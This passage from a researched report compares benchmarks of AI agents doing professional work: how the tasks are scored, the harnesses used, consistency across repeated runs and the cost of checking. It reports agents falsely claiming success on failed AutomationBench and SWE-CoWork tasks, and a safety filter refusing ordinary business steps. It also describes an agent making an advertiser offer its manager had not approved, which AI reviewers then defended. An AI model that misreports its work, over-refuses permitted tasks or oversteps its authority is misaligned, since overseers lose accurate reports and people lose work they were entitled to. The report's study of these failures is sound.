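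The biggest cause of the difference in scores is probably the kind of work. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and the deliverables are usually Microsoft Office files. RLI projects mostly call for visual or audio work, such as an animation or a piece of music, and models were generally weaker at that than at text. The RLI also left out writing, which made the difference larger. If writing had made up a fifth of the RLI and agents had succeeded at it as often as they did on GDPval, the best score would have been 18% (0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 74%) instead of 4%.

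Brand and Burnham also point to the length of the projects, which took people an average of 29 hours, compared with 7 hours for GDPval tasks. One published project required five short animations of a new pair of earbuds, plus the 3D models, and the client supplied only pictures. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it. Brand and Burnham suspect such projects take people a long time because they involve many fiddly details.

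Project length matters less than it seemed to in February. In July, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer. Transcribing music can be quick for a skilled musician but still too hard for a model, while models finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Average lengths also exaggerate the difference between the benchmarks, since the median is 11.5 hours for the RLI and about 5 for GDPval's public tasks.

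RLI projects are also mostly real commissions, whereas experts devised GDPval's tasks for the test. This makes the RLI more realistic, because a company that wants an earbud advertisement doesn't choose its brief to suit an AI model or a grader. But devised tasks aren't always easier. The best model scored only 30% on APEX-Agents, which uses office tasks devised for the test and refined to be hard for models.

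Unlike GDPval's graders, RLI judges also knew which deliverable came from a model, and their training covered common faults in AI work. This may have made them stricter. It probably also helped them catch real faults, but strictness can't explain the empty files and eight-second videos.

### Did poor harnesses hold the agents back?

In the first RLI tests, agents had one hour per project, and their computers lacked much of the relevant software. One harness ran on Linux, which doesn't support Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so agents had to use less capable alternatives. Another strongly encouraged agents to generate video with Google's Veo, so a model could plan a good advertisement and still fail because Veo garbled the on-screen text. A freelancer would have had better tools, so the early scores probably understate what the models could do.

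It is hard to say how much the scores understate the agents' ability. The developers told Brand and Burnham that they had installed more software and considerably extended the time limit before testing Claude Opus 4.5, which still passed on fewer than 4% of projects. The harness doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, at least for that model.

The July tests used a much more extensive setup. Each model worked in its own developer's coding harness, Claude Code or Codex, with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A separate agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the reviewer was satisfied or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found the separate review useful because agents tended to overrate their own work.

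The leaderboard has no score for an older model in this harness, so it doesn't show how much of the July rise came from the harness alone. But GPT-5.5 had the better setup and still beat Opus 4.6 by only two percentage points, so Fable 5's much higher score is probably due more to the model than to the harness. Fable 5 also had a larger budget, though, of up to $150 per project instead of $50.

That budget is large compared with the price of the work, since half of the projects cost the client $200 or less. If an attempt cost $50 on average, each accepted deliverable would cost about $316 at a success rate of 15.8% and $121 at 41.3%, not counting the cost of checking it. So a harness that brings out a model's best work may do so at a price that few clients would pay.

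The skew towards design is a separate problem that better software won't fix. Judges view every deliverable in a web browser, which favours work that people can assess by looking or listening. Agents should therefore do better than their RLI scores at a firm that mainly needs written reports, but an architecture practice has no reason to expect the same.

### Clean briefs and a finished version for comparison

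The automation rate may also make agents look more ready for autonomous work than they are. Before a freelancer starts, the client has usually decided what to commission and separated it from the rest of the business. The researchers then made sure that each brief and its files contained all the necessary information, put the brief under three standard headings and removed sensitive personal details. Brand and Burnham consider this clean setup fairly realistic for freelancing, but much less so for office work.

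Like GDPval, the RLI allows only one submission per task. In another published project, the client wants an engagement ring redesigned with a pointed oval stone instead of a rectangular one. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone looked crude, and the Center for AI Safety judged the result unprofessional. A real client could have asked for better prongs, and Fable 5 might have fixed them. Such feedback could raise the success rate, but the client would then be supervising the work.

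RLI judges also have a big advantage over a real client, because they can see a professional's finished version. On average they took only 11 minutes to reach a verdict, partly because the early deliverables had obvious faults. Mazeika and colleagues expect judging to take longer and judges to agree less often as the work improves. They could recheck every accepted deliverable when an agent had only six, but Fable 5.2 has about 99.

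AI models can't yet do this checking reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that could open the deliverables in the relevant software, and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate on earlier models matched that of human judges. The AI judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while human judges accepted 6.25%. Even if it accepted every good deliverable, about two thirds of the work it accepted was substandard. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a buyer choose between them, but a client who relied on it to approve finished work would have paid for a lot of bad designs.

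### What saturation would change

Brand and Burnham expect models to become more useful in practice as scores on the RLI and GDPval rise. But they argue that even models that saturated both benchmarks would change how people do their jobs without replacing them. Workers would spend less time producing drawings or spreadsheets and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers have begun to do with coding agents. They reason that someone would still have to work out what the client wants, write the brief and decide whether the result is good enough, which the benchmarks leave out.

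Mazeika and colleagues are less sure that people would keep the remaining work. They concede that an agent could pass every RLI project and still do worse than people at the kinds of work the RLI excludes. But they argue that an AI system that could do all current remote work, without being trained narrowly for the test, would probably have many of the general abilities people use to learn new jobs. It could then take over the planning and checking too. Their argument would be stronger if a model did well on the RLI and also handled vague requests and difficult clients without special training for either.

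Epoch's conclusion is weakest for freelancers. A salaried designer whose agent draws the floor plans still has meetings, revisions and other projects. But a freelancer may have been hired only for the floor plans, and a client who can get acceptable ones from an agent has no reason to post the project.

There are signs of this in the market. Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. More than half of the RLI's projects are that cheap. Huxiu also reports that the number of entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. A fall that broad may have causes besides AI, such as clients having less money to spend.

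A longer study found a smaller effect. In a working paper described in SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed almost 50,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the fields most exposed to AI fell by about 7%. Clients kept hiring, but they gave less weight to freelancers' education, experience and ratings and more to their hourly rates. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, written with Upwork, fits Epoch's view better because it found larger budgets and more hours for projects that involve AI. However, OpenAI sells the tools for those projects, and Upwork earns money when clients post them.

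None of this shows what would happen near saturation, because the best agent could complete only about one RLI project in 24 when Siddiq and Zhang's data ended in March 2026. By November, the best agent could complete about two in five. If clients still hire 3D artists and architects in similar numbers once agents can do most of these projects, and pay them mainly to plan and check, Epoch's conclusion will hold even for freelancers. It will be wrong for the market the RLI was built to represent if those clients stop posting projects and approve the agents' work themselves.

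## Simulated workplaces with tools, files and rules

In the Remote Labor Index, an agent gets a clear brief and the files it needs. An office worker has to find the right files among hundreds of others, some of them out of date, and the rule for handling them may be in an email from last month. Simulated workplaces recreate part of this difficulty. Their makers fill copies of office applications, such as email, spreadsheets and a customer database, with invented records and let an agent work in them. Because they know what every record contained at the start, they can check what the agent changed instead of relying on its own report.

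In 2024, Xu and colleagues built an early example, TheAgentCompany, which simulated a small software company and used language models to play the agent's coworkers. According to *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), these coworkers mostly served as sources of information. That paper describes a later benchmark with more demanding coworkers.

### AutomationBench

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes one task from start to finish. The agent gets a message that a deal with Meridian Corp has closed, and it has to mark the deal as won and notify the right team. The customer database lists three companies with "Meridian" in their names. The spreadsheets give two exchange rates for the euro and two categories for the customer, and only the newest entries count. Under those entries, the €120,000 deal is worth $156,000 and Meridian is an "enterprise" customer.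 According to a rule in an email, news of enterprise deals goes to the executive team, and also to the support team if the customer has a serious complaint open. Meridian has one, but the database lists it under the parent company.

When the agent stops, a program runs six checks. The agent must have marked the right deal as won and sent both teams an email with the correct amount and category. It must not have emailed any of the three other teams, so it can't pass by emailing everyone. If any check fails, the agent fails the task. The agent can't ask questions, and the program ignores whatever the agent writes about its own work.

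Zapier's leaderboard uses 657 private tasks from sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. OpenAI reported 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models have done better, with top scores now ranging from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations.

Agents that failed usually reported success. In one analysis, they did so in 72% of failures by Anthropic's Opus model, 84% by GPT-5.4 and 91% by Google's Gemini. A manager who relied on these reports would have missed most of the failures, and would have had to check the database to find them. Those models are no longer the best, and newer ones may report more accurately.

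Zapier has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells automation software and invites readers to try the models in it. However, a table of mostly failed tasks does not obviously help sell that software.

### APEX-Agents

Mercor, which sells tasks for training AI models, built the APEX-Agents benchmark around the work of investment banks, consultancies and law firms. Teams of professionals spent five to ten days acting out client projects, with one person playing the customer and others playing roles such as partner or analyst (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, *APEX-Agents*, 2026). They sent emails, did research and produced finished work. The 33 resulting "worlds" contain an average of 166 files each. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can complete only by using those files.

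The tasks are narrower than the projects. One is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using the share price in a valuation model and the earnings in a separate set of accounts. Only 58 of the 480 tasks require the agent to create or edit a file, and the rest need only a written reply. When other experts tried 96 of the tasks, they took an average of 1.4 hours per task.

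In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash had the top score, 24.0%, and by February the top score had risen to about 30%. By late September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, and Mercor's *APEX newsletter* later reported 82.4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These figures measure different things. The 24.0% is the share of tasks on which the agent met every requirement, with about four requirements per task. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* explains that the leaderboard now ranks models by the average share of requirements they meet. The January leader scored 39.5% on that measure. It is therefore fairer to compare 39.5% with 75.5%, which is still a very large improvement in eight months.

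The tasks had also become harder. In September, Mercor (2026) released a revised version that hid some of the context in the worlds' emails and other files, as a firm's conventions might be hidden in its old documents. Mercor also replaced the AI model that graded the answers. The new grader gives no credit for "scattergunning", in which an agent offers several answers to a question in the hope that one is right. Both changes should lower scores. Mercor also changed the limit on an agent's work from 250 steps to 100 turns. *APEX-Agents 1.1* (Mercor, 2026) warns that results with a different limit may not be comparable.

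As with GDPval, some of the improvement may come from training for this kind of test. Mercor published all 480 original tasks with their answers and licenses more than 50,000 other tasks written by the same network of experts. When Mercor (2026) trained two models on 1,928 such tasks, both completed more of the benchmark. A bank whose work resembles the tasks would also benefit from that training.

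Even a perfect score would leave much of the job untested. Mercor surveyed 227 bankers, analysts, consultants and lawyers before writing the tasks, and they spent only 47% of their time on core activities. The rest went on meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time.

### Agents' Last Exam

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) designed Agents' Last Exam to cover far more kinds of work. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks, about 90% of them private, from 55 fields including manufacturing, finance, law and film editing. Agents work on a computer with the software professionals use. One task is to move a running cheetah from one video into footage of a race, which involves tracking the animal, cutting it out of every frame and matching the colours.

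Most tasks use what Sun and colleagues call gate-and-score grading. When an agent writes a program to guide a cutting machine, for example, it gets zero if the tool would collide with something, however good the rest of the program is. Otherwise, its score depends on how closely the finished part matches the expert's. A workshop would judge the program in a similar way, because a collision can break the machine.

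The best combination in the paper, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, earned full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks, including 38.1% of those in the easiest of three tiers and none in the hardest. In September OpenAI reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, but these two figures also seem to be on different scales. OpenAI's table gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 48.7%, whereas Sun and colleagues found that it earned full marks on only 22.0% of tasks. With partial credit, its average score across the three tiers in their tests comes to about 40%. OpenAI's figures therefore probably include partial credit too, and may also reflect a newer set of tasks or a better harness. In OpenAI's table, Astra was less than six points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

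Sun and colleagues also examined why Claude Opus 4.7 failed. In about three quarters of its failures, it had misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach, which they attribute to a lack of specialist knowledge. Agents often wrote small programs instead of using professional software. Models that score over 90% on GPQA may still not know which program an architect would use to turn a drawing into a 3D model, because GPQA tests sciences such as chemistry.

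Snorkel AI, which sells training data, helped fund the benchmark.

### GDPx and ORGWorld

GDPx, SemiAnalysis' benchmark of specialist work, has 206 tasks. When Kan and colleagues released it on November 1, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%. SemiAnalysis made the tasks with 14 specialist data companies, some of which presumably sell similar tasks to AI developers. Developers are more likely to buy such tasks if their models do badly on the benchmark.

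Strict grading doesn't always lead to scores this low. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 workdays of nine hours each. The agent has a company handbook, nine business systems and 15 simulated colleagues. It has to keep up with routine duties while coordinating a project across several departments. Only colleagues can do some parts of the project, and new events keep changing the agent's priorities. The agent passes a day only if it completes every required duty and does nothing forbidden. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 31. But 13 of the 18 models passed fewer than one in five, so the choice of model matters a great deal for this kind of work.

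### Why scores from the same months differ so much

The following table lists leading scores from September to early December 2026.

| Benchmark | Leading score | Model | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPx, at release | 12% | Claude Opus 5.5 | Varies by field; all or nothing in finance and law |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | GPT-6 Astra | Tasks on which every check passes |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | GPT-6 Astra | Probably average score with partial credit |
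| ORGWorld | 69.6% | Claude Fable 5.2 | Days with every duty done and nothing forbidden |
| APEX-Agents | 75.5% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Average share of requirements met |

Much of the difference comes from how the makers chose the tasks. In January, Gemini 3 Flash completed 25.9% of the legal tasks in APEX-Agents. Ten months and several generations of models later, nearly every model scored exactly zero on GDPx's legal tasks. Kan and colleagues had looked for tasks that the best models would usually fail, so the lower scores don't mean that models had become worse at law.

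Claude Opus 5 scores 54.5% on APEX-Accounting, another Mercor benchmark. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) tested the same model and twelve junior accountants on simplified versions of four of the benchmark's tasks. Opus 5 got everything right in all 20 attempts and took less than ten minutes each time. The accountants averaged about 37%, and most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Four tasks are a very small sample, but the results show that a model that scores 54.5% on a hard benchmark isn't necessarily worse than the people who do the work.

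The rules for awarding credit can also change a score enormously. In the next table, each row gives two scores for the same attempts.

| Benchmark | Model | With partial credit | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Claude Fable 5 | 79% | 51% |
| Agents' Last Exam, easiest tier | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 64.7% | 38.1% |
| APEX-Agents, January | Gemini 3 Flash | 39.5% | 24.0% |
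| SWE-CoWork | Two leading models | about 63% | under 8% |

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests models on programming assignments in simulated companies. The best models score 63% with partial credit and 8% with all-or-nothing grading. An employer who plans to have a programmer finish the agent's work could reasonably use the 63% figure, although someone would first have to find what the agent got wrong or left out. The 8% figure is more relevant for work that goes straight to a customer.

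All-or-nothing scores are only as strict as their checks, as the audit of APEX-SWE showed. Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) describes a task in which the agent prepares for an audit. It has to create a shared folder with four documents, including financial records that show revenue of $47.2 million, give two auditors temporary access, resolve two technical incidents and delete an old budget report. Five checks confirm that both incidents are resolved, that the folder exists and holds exactly four files, and that the auditors can view it. None covers the revenue figure or the deletion. An agent could pass after giving the auditors the wrong revenue, but would score zero for adding a harmless fifth file. ServiceNow created the original benchmark and sells software for the kind of operations it simulates.

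The harness also affects scores. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.4 earned full marks on 7.2% of tasks in Codex and 20.5% in OpenClaw, another harness. That gap is an extreme case. Sun and colleagues calculate that among well-built harnesses, the choice of model makes about three times as much difference as the choice of harness.

Finally, safety filters lower some scores. AI companies use them to block requests that might help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, but the filters also block harmless work. AutomationBench tests ordinary work in departments such as sales and human resources, yet Claude Fable 5.1's filter blocked steps in about 40% of the tasks. The older Claude Opus 5 did those steps instead, and Fable 5.1's published score of 31.4% includes the tasks the two models completed together.

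On GDPx, refusals mainly affect cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking without those fields, and argue that either ranking could be correct. The second is better for comparing what the models could do without the filters that cause refusals. For an employer with biology work to delegate, however, a refusal is a failure, although the employer at least knows about it, unlike the false reports of success in AutomationBench.

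### Would saturation show that agents are ready for industry?

Sun and colleagues argue that saturating Agents' Last Exam would show that AI can perform the underlying work "at a level sufficient for real industrial adoption". They also write that an agent that passes the exam for a profession has shown it is ready for sustained, valuable work in that profession.

The benchmark has better grounds for such a claim than most. Its tasks, most of them private, come from finished professional projects, and the agent has to operate real software instead of describing what it would do. The gates also prevent an agent from making up for a disastrous error with good work elsewhere.

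But the benchmark includes only tasks whose results are easy to verify. Sun and colleagues say they would reject "design an RPG game with monsters" because there is no objective test of whether the game is good. They would accept a request to rebuild an existing game, since a program can compare the copy with the original. A game studio needs both kinds of work, and design is harder to leave to an agent working alone. An agent could get a top score on the benchmark without having to decide what is worth making.

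The experts also specify each task in advance, including the input files, software and expected deliverable, so the benchmark, like GDPval, doesn't test whether an agent can decide which tasks need doing.

"Industrial adoption" is ambiguous because it can include agents whose work employees check. Firms can adopt an agent this way long before it saturates a benchmark. Saturation may also not be enough to bring about adoption. Barton notes that benchmark scores have risen sharply while AI seems to have added little, if anything, to productivity growth in US statistics. Sun and colleagues attribute the small economic effect largely to benchmarks that don't measure real work. Better benchmarks may help, but the consequences of errors and the effort of connecting an agent to a firm's systems could also hold adoption back.

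A narrower version of the claim is more convincing. If an agent saturated the private machining tasks, a workshop with a simulator that could detect collisions and measure the finished part could reasonably let the agent write machine programs without a person reading each one. The benchmark doesn't show that an agent could do the machinist's whole job. Testing that would require putting agents in real workshops and counting the ruined parts, missed orders and hours of supervision.

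### Colleagues and consequences

Mercor's CoworkerBench tests how an agent behaves around other people. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent takes over a job at a simulated company for a day. The practical work, such as updating a schedule, is easy, but the agent has to deal with colleagues, played by language models, who have their own goals and authority.

In one task, the agent is a programming director at a television station, where a national broadcast has displaced a local show. GPT-6.2 Astra rebuilt the schedule and told everyone who needed to know. It also offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager approved it. In one attempt, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read the email.

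Such mistakes were common. Agents passed 92.8% of the checks they could satisfy alone with the material they had, but only 69.7% of those that depended on their relationship with other people. They passed 61.3% of the checks that involved discretion or fairness. Letting models reason for longer reduced failures to take a required action by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%.

A more capable model may not be much better at keeping confidences. Across 15 models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index correlated at .87 with performance on most of the checks, but at only .30 with performance on those that tested keeping confidences. The second figure is based on just 36 checks, and human reviewers disagreed with the benchmark's AI grader more about those than about the others.

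People found the simulated workdays hard too. Professionals who took the agent's place without AI help passed 39.6% of the checks and got through only 6.2% of the days without failing one. They were new to the company, and the clock ran eight times faster than normal, so they would surely do better in their own jobs. But the best agent beat them on every type of check, including discretion. So failing some of these days isn't evidence that an agent is worse than a new employee.

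A second AI model is a poor safeguard against improper offers if it accepts the same behaviour as the agent. Barres and colleagues gave five models the records of completed workdays, without the list of checks, and asked whether the agent had handled each day well. Four of the five approved more than half of the days that the benchmark's grader had failed. They approved both days with the unauthorised advertising offer every time they reviewed them, and several of their explanations defended the offer.

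Simulated colleagues are also easier to deal with than real ones, partly because they won't remember a month later that the agent embarrassed them in front of a client. Barres et al. concede that their simulated colleagues may be unusually patient and cooperative, and note that those in some other benchmarks, including ORGWorld, follow a script.

Even so, agents struggle to get information out of simulated colleagues. In SWE-CoWork, the programming benchmark, the requirements for each assignment are spread among 26 colleagues and the company's records. Claude Opus 5.5 put its first question on a subject to the right person 93% of the time, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Poor communication wasn't the only problem. When Xuan gave two leading models all the requirements at the start, they passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but completed no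 more assignments. In addition, 31% of the requirements that agents reported as complete failed their tests.

An agent's actions in a simulation also have limited consequences. The simulation ends before any advertiser could take its business elsewhere because the television station withdrew its offer. In AutomationBench, a program detects the wrong exchange rate as soon as the agent stops, but at a real company the mistake might go into a quarterly report and be discovered a year later, after other people had used the figure.

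### Work that nobody assigned

Most benchmarks begin with an instruction. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Microsoft, instead gave agents an employee's emails, chats, calendar and files. The agents had to work out what the employee still needed to do, then do it. The simulated company had 120 outstanding tasks across 44 employees. The best of 17 models, Claude Opus 5.5, earned 70% of the available credit, and the worst earned 23%.

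The stronger models found nearly all the tasks and lost credit mainly while carrying them out. GPT-6.1 Sol overlooked only about one task in each run of 120, but in 41% of the tasks it attempted, it stopped to ask a question or reported that it was stuck, which the benchmark counts as a failure. Some of those questions were unnecessary, since other models completed the same tasks without asking. But in an office, an agent that asks which of two rules applies may be more useful than one that guesses, if someone has time to answer.

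Grok 4.7 treated 88% of the finished requests on its lists as still open, or about 68 in each run. Chen and colleagues let the agents carry out only the tasks that really were outstanding, so these mistakes lowered Grok's score for finding tasks but not its overall score, which was the fourth best. At a real company without that restriction, the agent might have answered old emails again and redone finished reports.

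AutoBuddy is also a limited test of initiative, because every task begins with a request somewhere in the files. The agent has to notice the request, such as a colleague asking for a report, but it doesn't have to identify work that the company needs and nobody has asked for.

*DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from Surge AI, another company that sells training data, comes closer to this. In one case, a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. To qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit, she must have lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly told her that either date would work, but didn't warn her that she would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027.

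Anna hadn't asked about a later sale, but a good accountant would have raised the possibility, because property sales often take longer than planned. Surge AI could test for this warning only because someone thought of the deadline when designing the case. Simulations can include only the problems their makers think of, and in a real job some of the most expensive problems are ones that nobody at the firm has seen before.

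## Repeated runs, task length and the cost of checking

Two agents with the same average score can need very different amounts of checking. Suppose one always enters invoices correctly and always gets tax forms wrong, while the other has a 50% chance of getting any document right. On equal numbers of invoices and forms, both score 50% on average. An employer can give the first agent invoices without checking them afterward, but has to check everything the second produces.

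A score based on single attempts doesn't separate these cases. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) finds this problem in several well-known benchmarks. Real agents tend to be a mixture of them. METR gave GPT-5 software tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

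### Twenty steps in a row

Errors also accumulate within a task. Suppose the junior analyst's cash-flow forecast takes 20 steps, and the result is right only if every step is right. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will get the whole forecast right 54% of the time (0.97^20). To get 95% of forecasts right, it must get each step right about 99.7% of the time (0.95^(1/20)), which means making one error in about 390 steps instead of the one in 33 it makes at 97%.

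This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, but real errors often cluster. An agent that misreads the firm's template may make six mistakes in one forecast and none in the next nine. Its error rate is still 3% per step, but nine of its ten forecasts are right.

An agent can also find and fix its own mistakes, for instance by checking whether the balance sheet balances. If it corrects half of them, its error rate falls to 1.5% per step and it gets 74% of forecasts right. If it corrects nine in ten, it gets 94% right. Such a test misses some mistakes, though. For example, the balance sheet will still balance if the agent has used last year's tax rate throughout.

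### The same task several times

Vidgen and colleagues ran each model eight times on every task in APEX-Agents, the benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three attempts at each of 100 everyday tasks with messy and conflicting files. The table shows how often the models passed, in per cent.

| Benchmark and model | Average for one attempt | Passed every time | Passed sometimes | Never passed |
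|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash (8 attempts) | 24.0 | 13.4 | 23.3 | 63.3 |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.2 (8 attempts) | 23.0 | 11.0 | 29.0 | 60.0 |
| ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra (3 attempts) | 62.5 | 48.8 | 26.3 | 24.9 |

Gemini 3 Flash passed about one task in seven on all eight attempts. If it had had a 24% chance on every task, it would almost never have passed one eight times in a row. A firm could hand over tasks like these, but it would first have to identify them through repeated tests on work with known answers. GPT-6 Astra's higher figure isn't directly comparable, because it is a much newer model and had only three attempts per task.

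On a revised version of APEX-Agents, GPT-6 Astra passed 56.3% of tasks on all four attempts, more than any other model. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the inconsistency to models searching the emails for the firm's conventions in some runs of a task but not in others. GPT-5.6 Sol searched in only about 15% of its runs, although its instructions said that the files could contain such information, and it did significantly better when it searched. A harness that made the model search every time might remove some of the variation.

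A failed attempt can still be useful. In one ShellBench task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for a group and name the files that support the choice. Agents picked the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed. In 518, the only fault was a missing source. The benchmark's AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on about one decision in ten, so the grading may account for some of the differences between runs.

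### Easy questions, sixteen times

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested consistency on questions that people typically answer in about a minute. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in a group test the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. The researchers collected six answers to each question and used them to calculate how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

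The five best models got 96 to 98% of single answers right, but averaged only 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. This stricter requirement also turned small differences between models into large ones.

| Model | One answer | Same question, four times | Four questions, four times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |

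The results also show that GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are not independent when it repeats the same question. If they were, it would get the question right four times in a row 91.5% of the time (0.978^4). It does so 97.5% of the time, because it tends to get a question either always right or always wrong. Across the four versions, however, its score is close to the 90% that independent errors would produce (0.975^4), so failing one version is weak evidence that a model will fail the others. An employer will therefore learn much less from testing an agent 100 times on one invoice than from testing it on 100 different invoices.

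These scores don't measure how often models fail at everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. People working without a calculator or other tools answered the original question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time. Nobody tested whether they could be right 16 times, so the exam doesn't show that people are more consistent than models.

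Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so this weakness matters more for an agent that reads scanned receipts than for one that edits contracts. More computation may not fix it. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score for 16 correct answers from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

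### METR's time horizon

Long tasks usually offer more chances to go wrong. METR's time horizon measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's chance of success falls to a given level. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, or an estimate if METR has no reliable times.
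2. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. The set contained about 230 tasks from about 80 families in March 2026, according to METR (2026).
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success at each task length. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve uses the logarithm of the length, so doubling a task from one hour to two reduces the odds of success by the same factor as doubling it from two to four.
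4. METR reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve has the form *p* = 1/(1 + (*T*/*h*)^*b*), where *T* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. These two points give a *b* of about 0.81. The curve would then put the 95% horizon at under four minutes and the 99% horizon at about half a minute.

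The half-minute figure is rough. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The curve may also have the wrong shape. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, a task's length makes little difference to how hard it is for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Still, an employer who needs work to be right 99 times in 100 can't rely on a horizon measured at a 50% success rate.

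*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says the interval is so wide because the model had nearly saturated the tasks. There were also few very long tasks, and their human completion times were more often guesses. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Several stronger models have come out since.

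The human completion times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successful ones would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. The rate of growth is more certain, since the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, the new estimates generally stayed within the old confidence intervals.

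A 12-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work unsupervised. The agent often finishes the task several times faster than a person would. The people METR timed were new to each task, so the comparison is with a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the firm's software might need much less than 12 hours for the same work.

Most of METR's tasks are also self-contained software work with clear instructions and automatic checks. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. METR found similar growth in time horizons in other fields, but the horizons differed in length, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

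METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse on work that required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Designing a test for other people to use is much closer to the unspecified part of a job than fixing a known fault in a program is.

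The time horizon is also a poor guide to how an agent will do on large numbers of short tasks. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The analyst's 40 quarterly forecasts are likewise 40 tasks, and an agent may still get a few wrong even if its horizon is far longer than any one of them.

### What checking costs

An agent that often fails can still save time if someone checks its work. Suppose a person needs seven hours to do a task and one hour to check the agent's attempt, and redoes the task from scratch if the agent failed. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the expected human time is 1 + 7(1 − *p*) hours.

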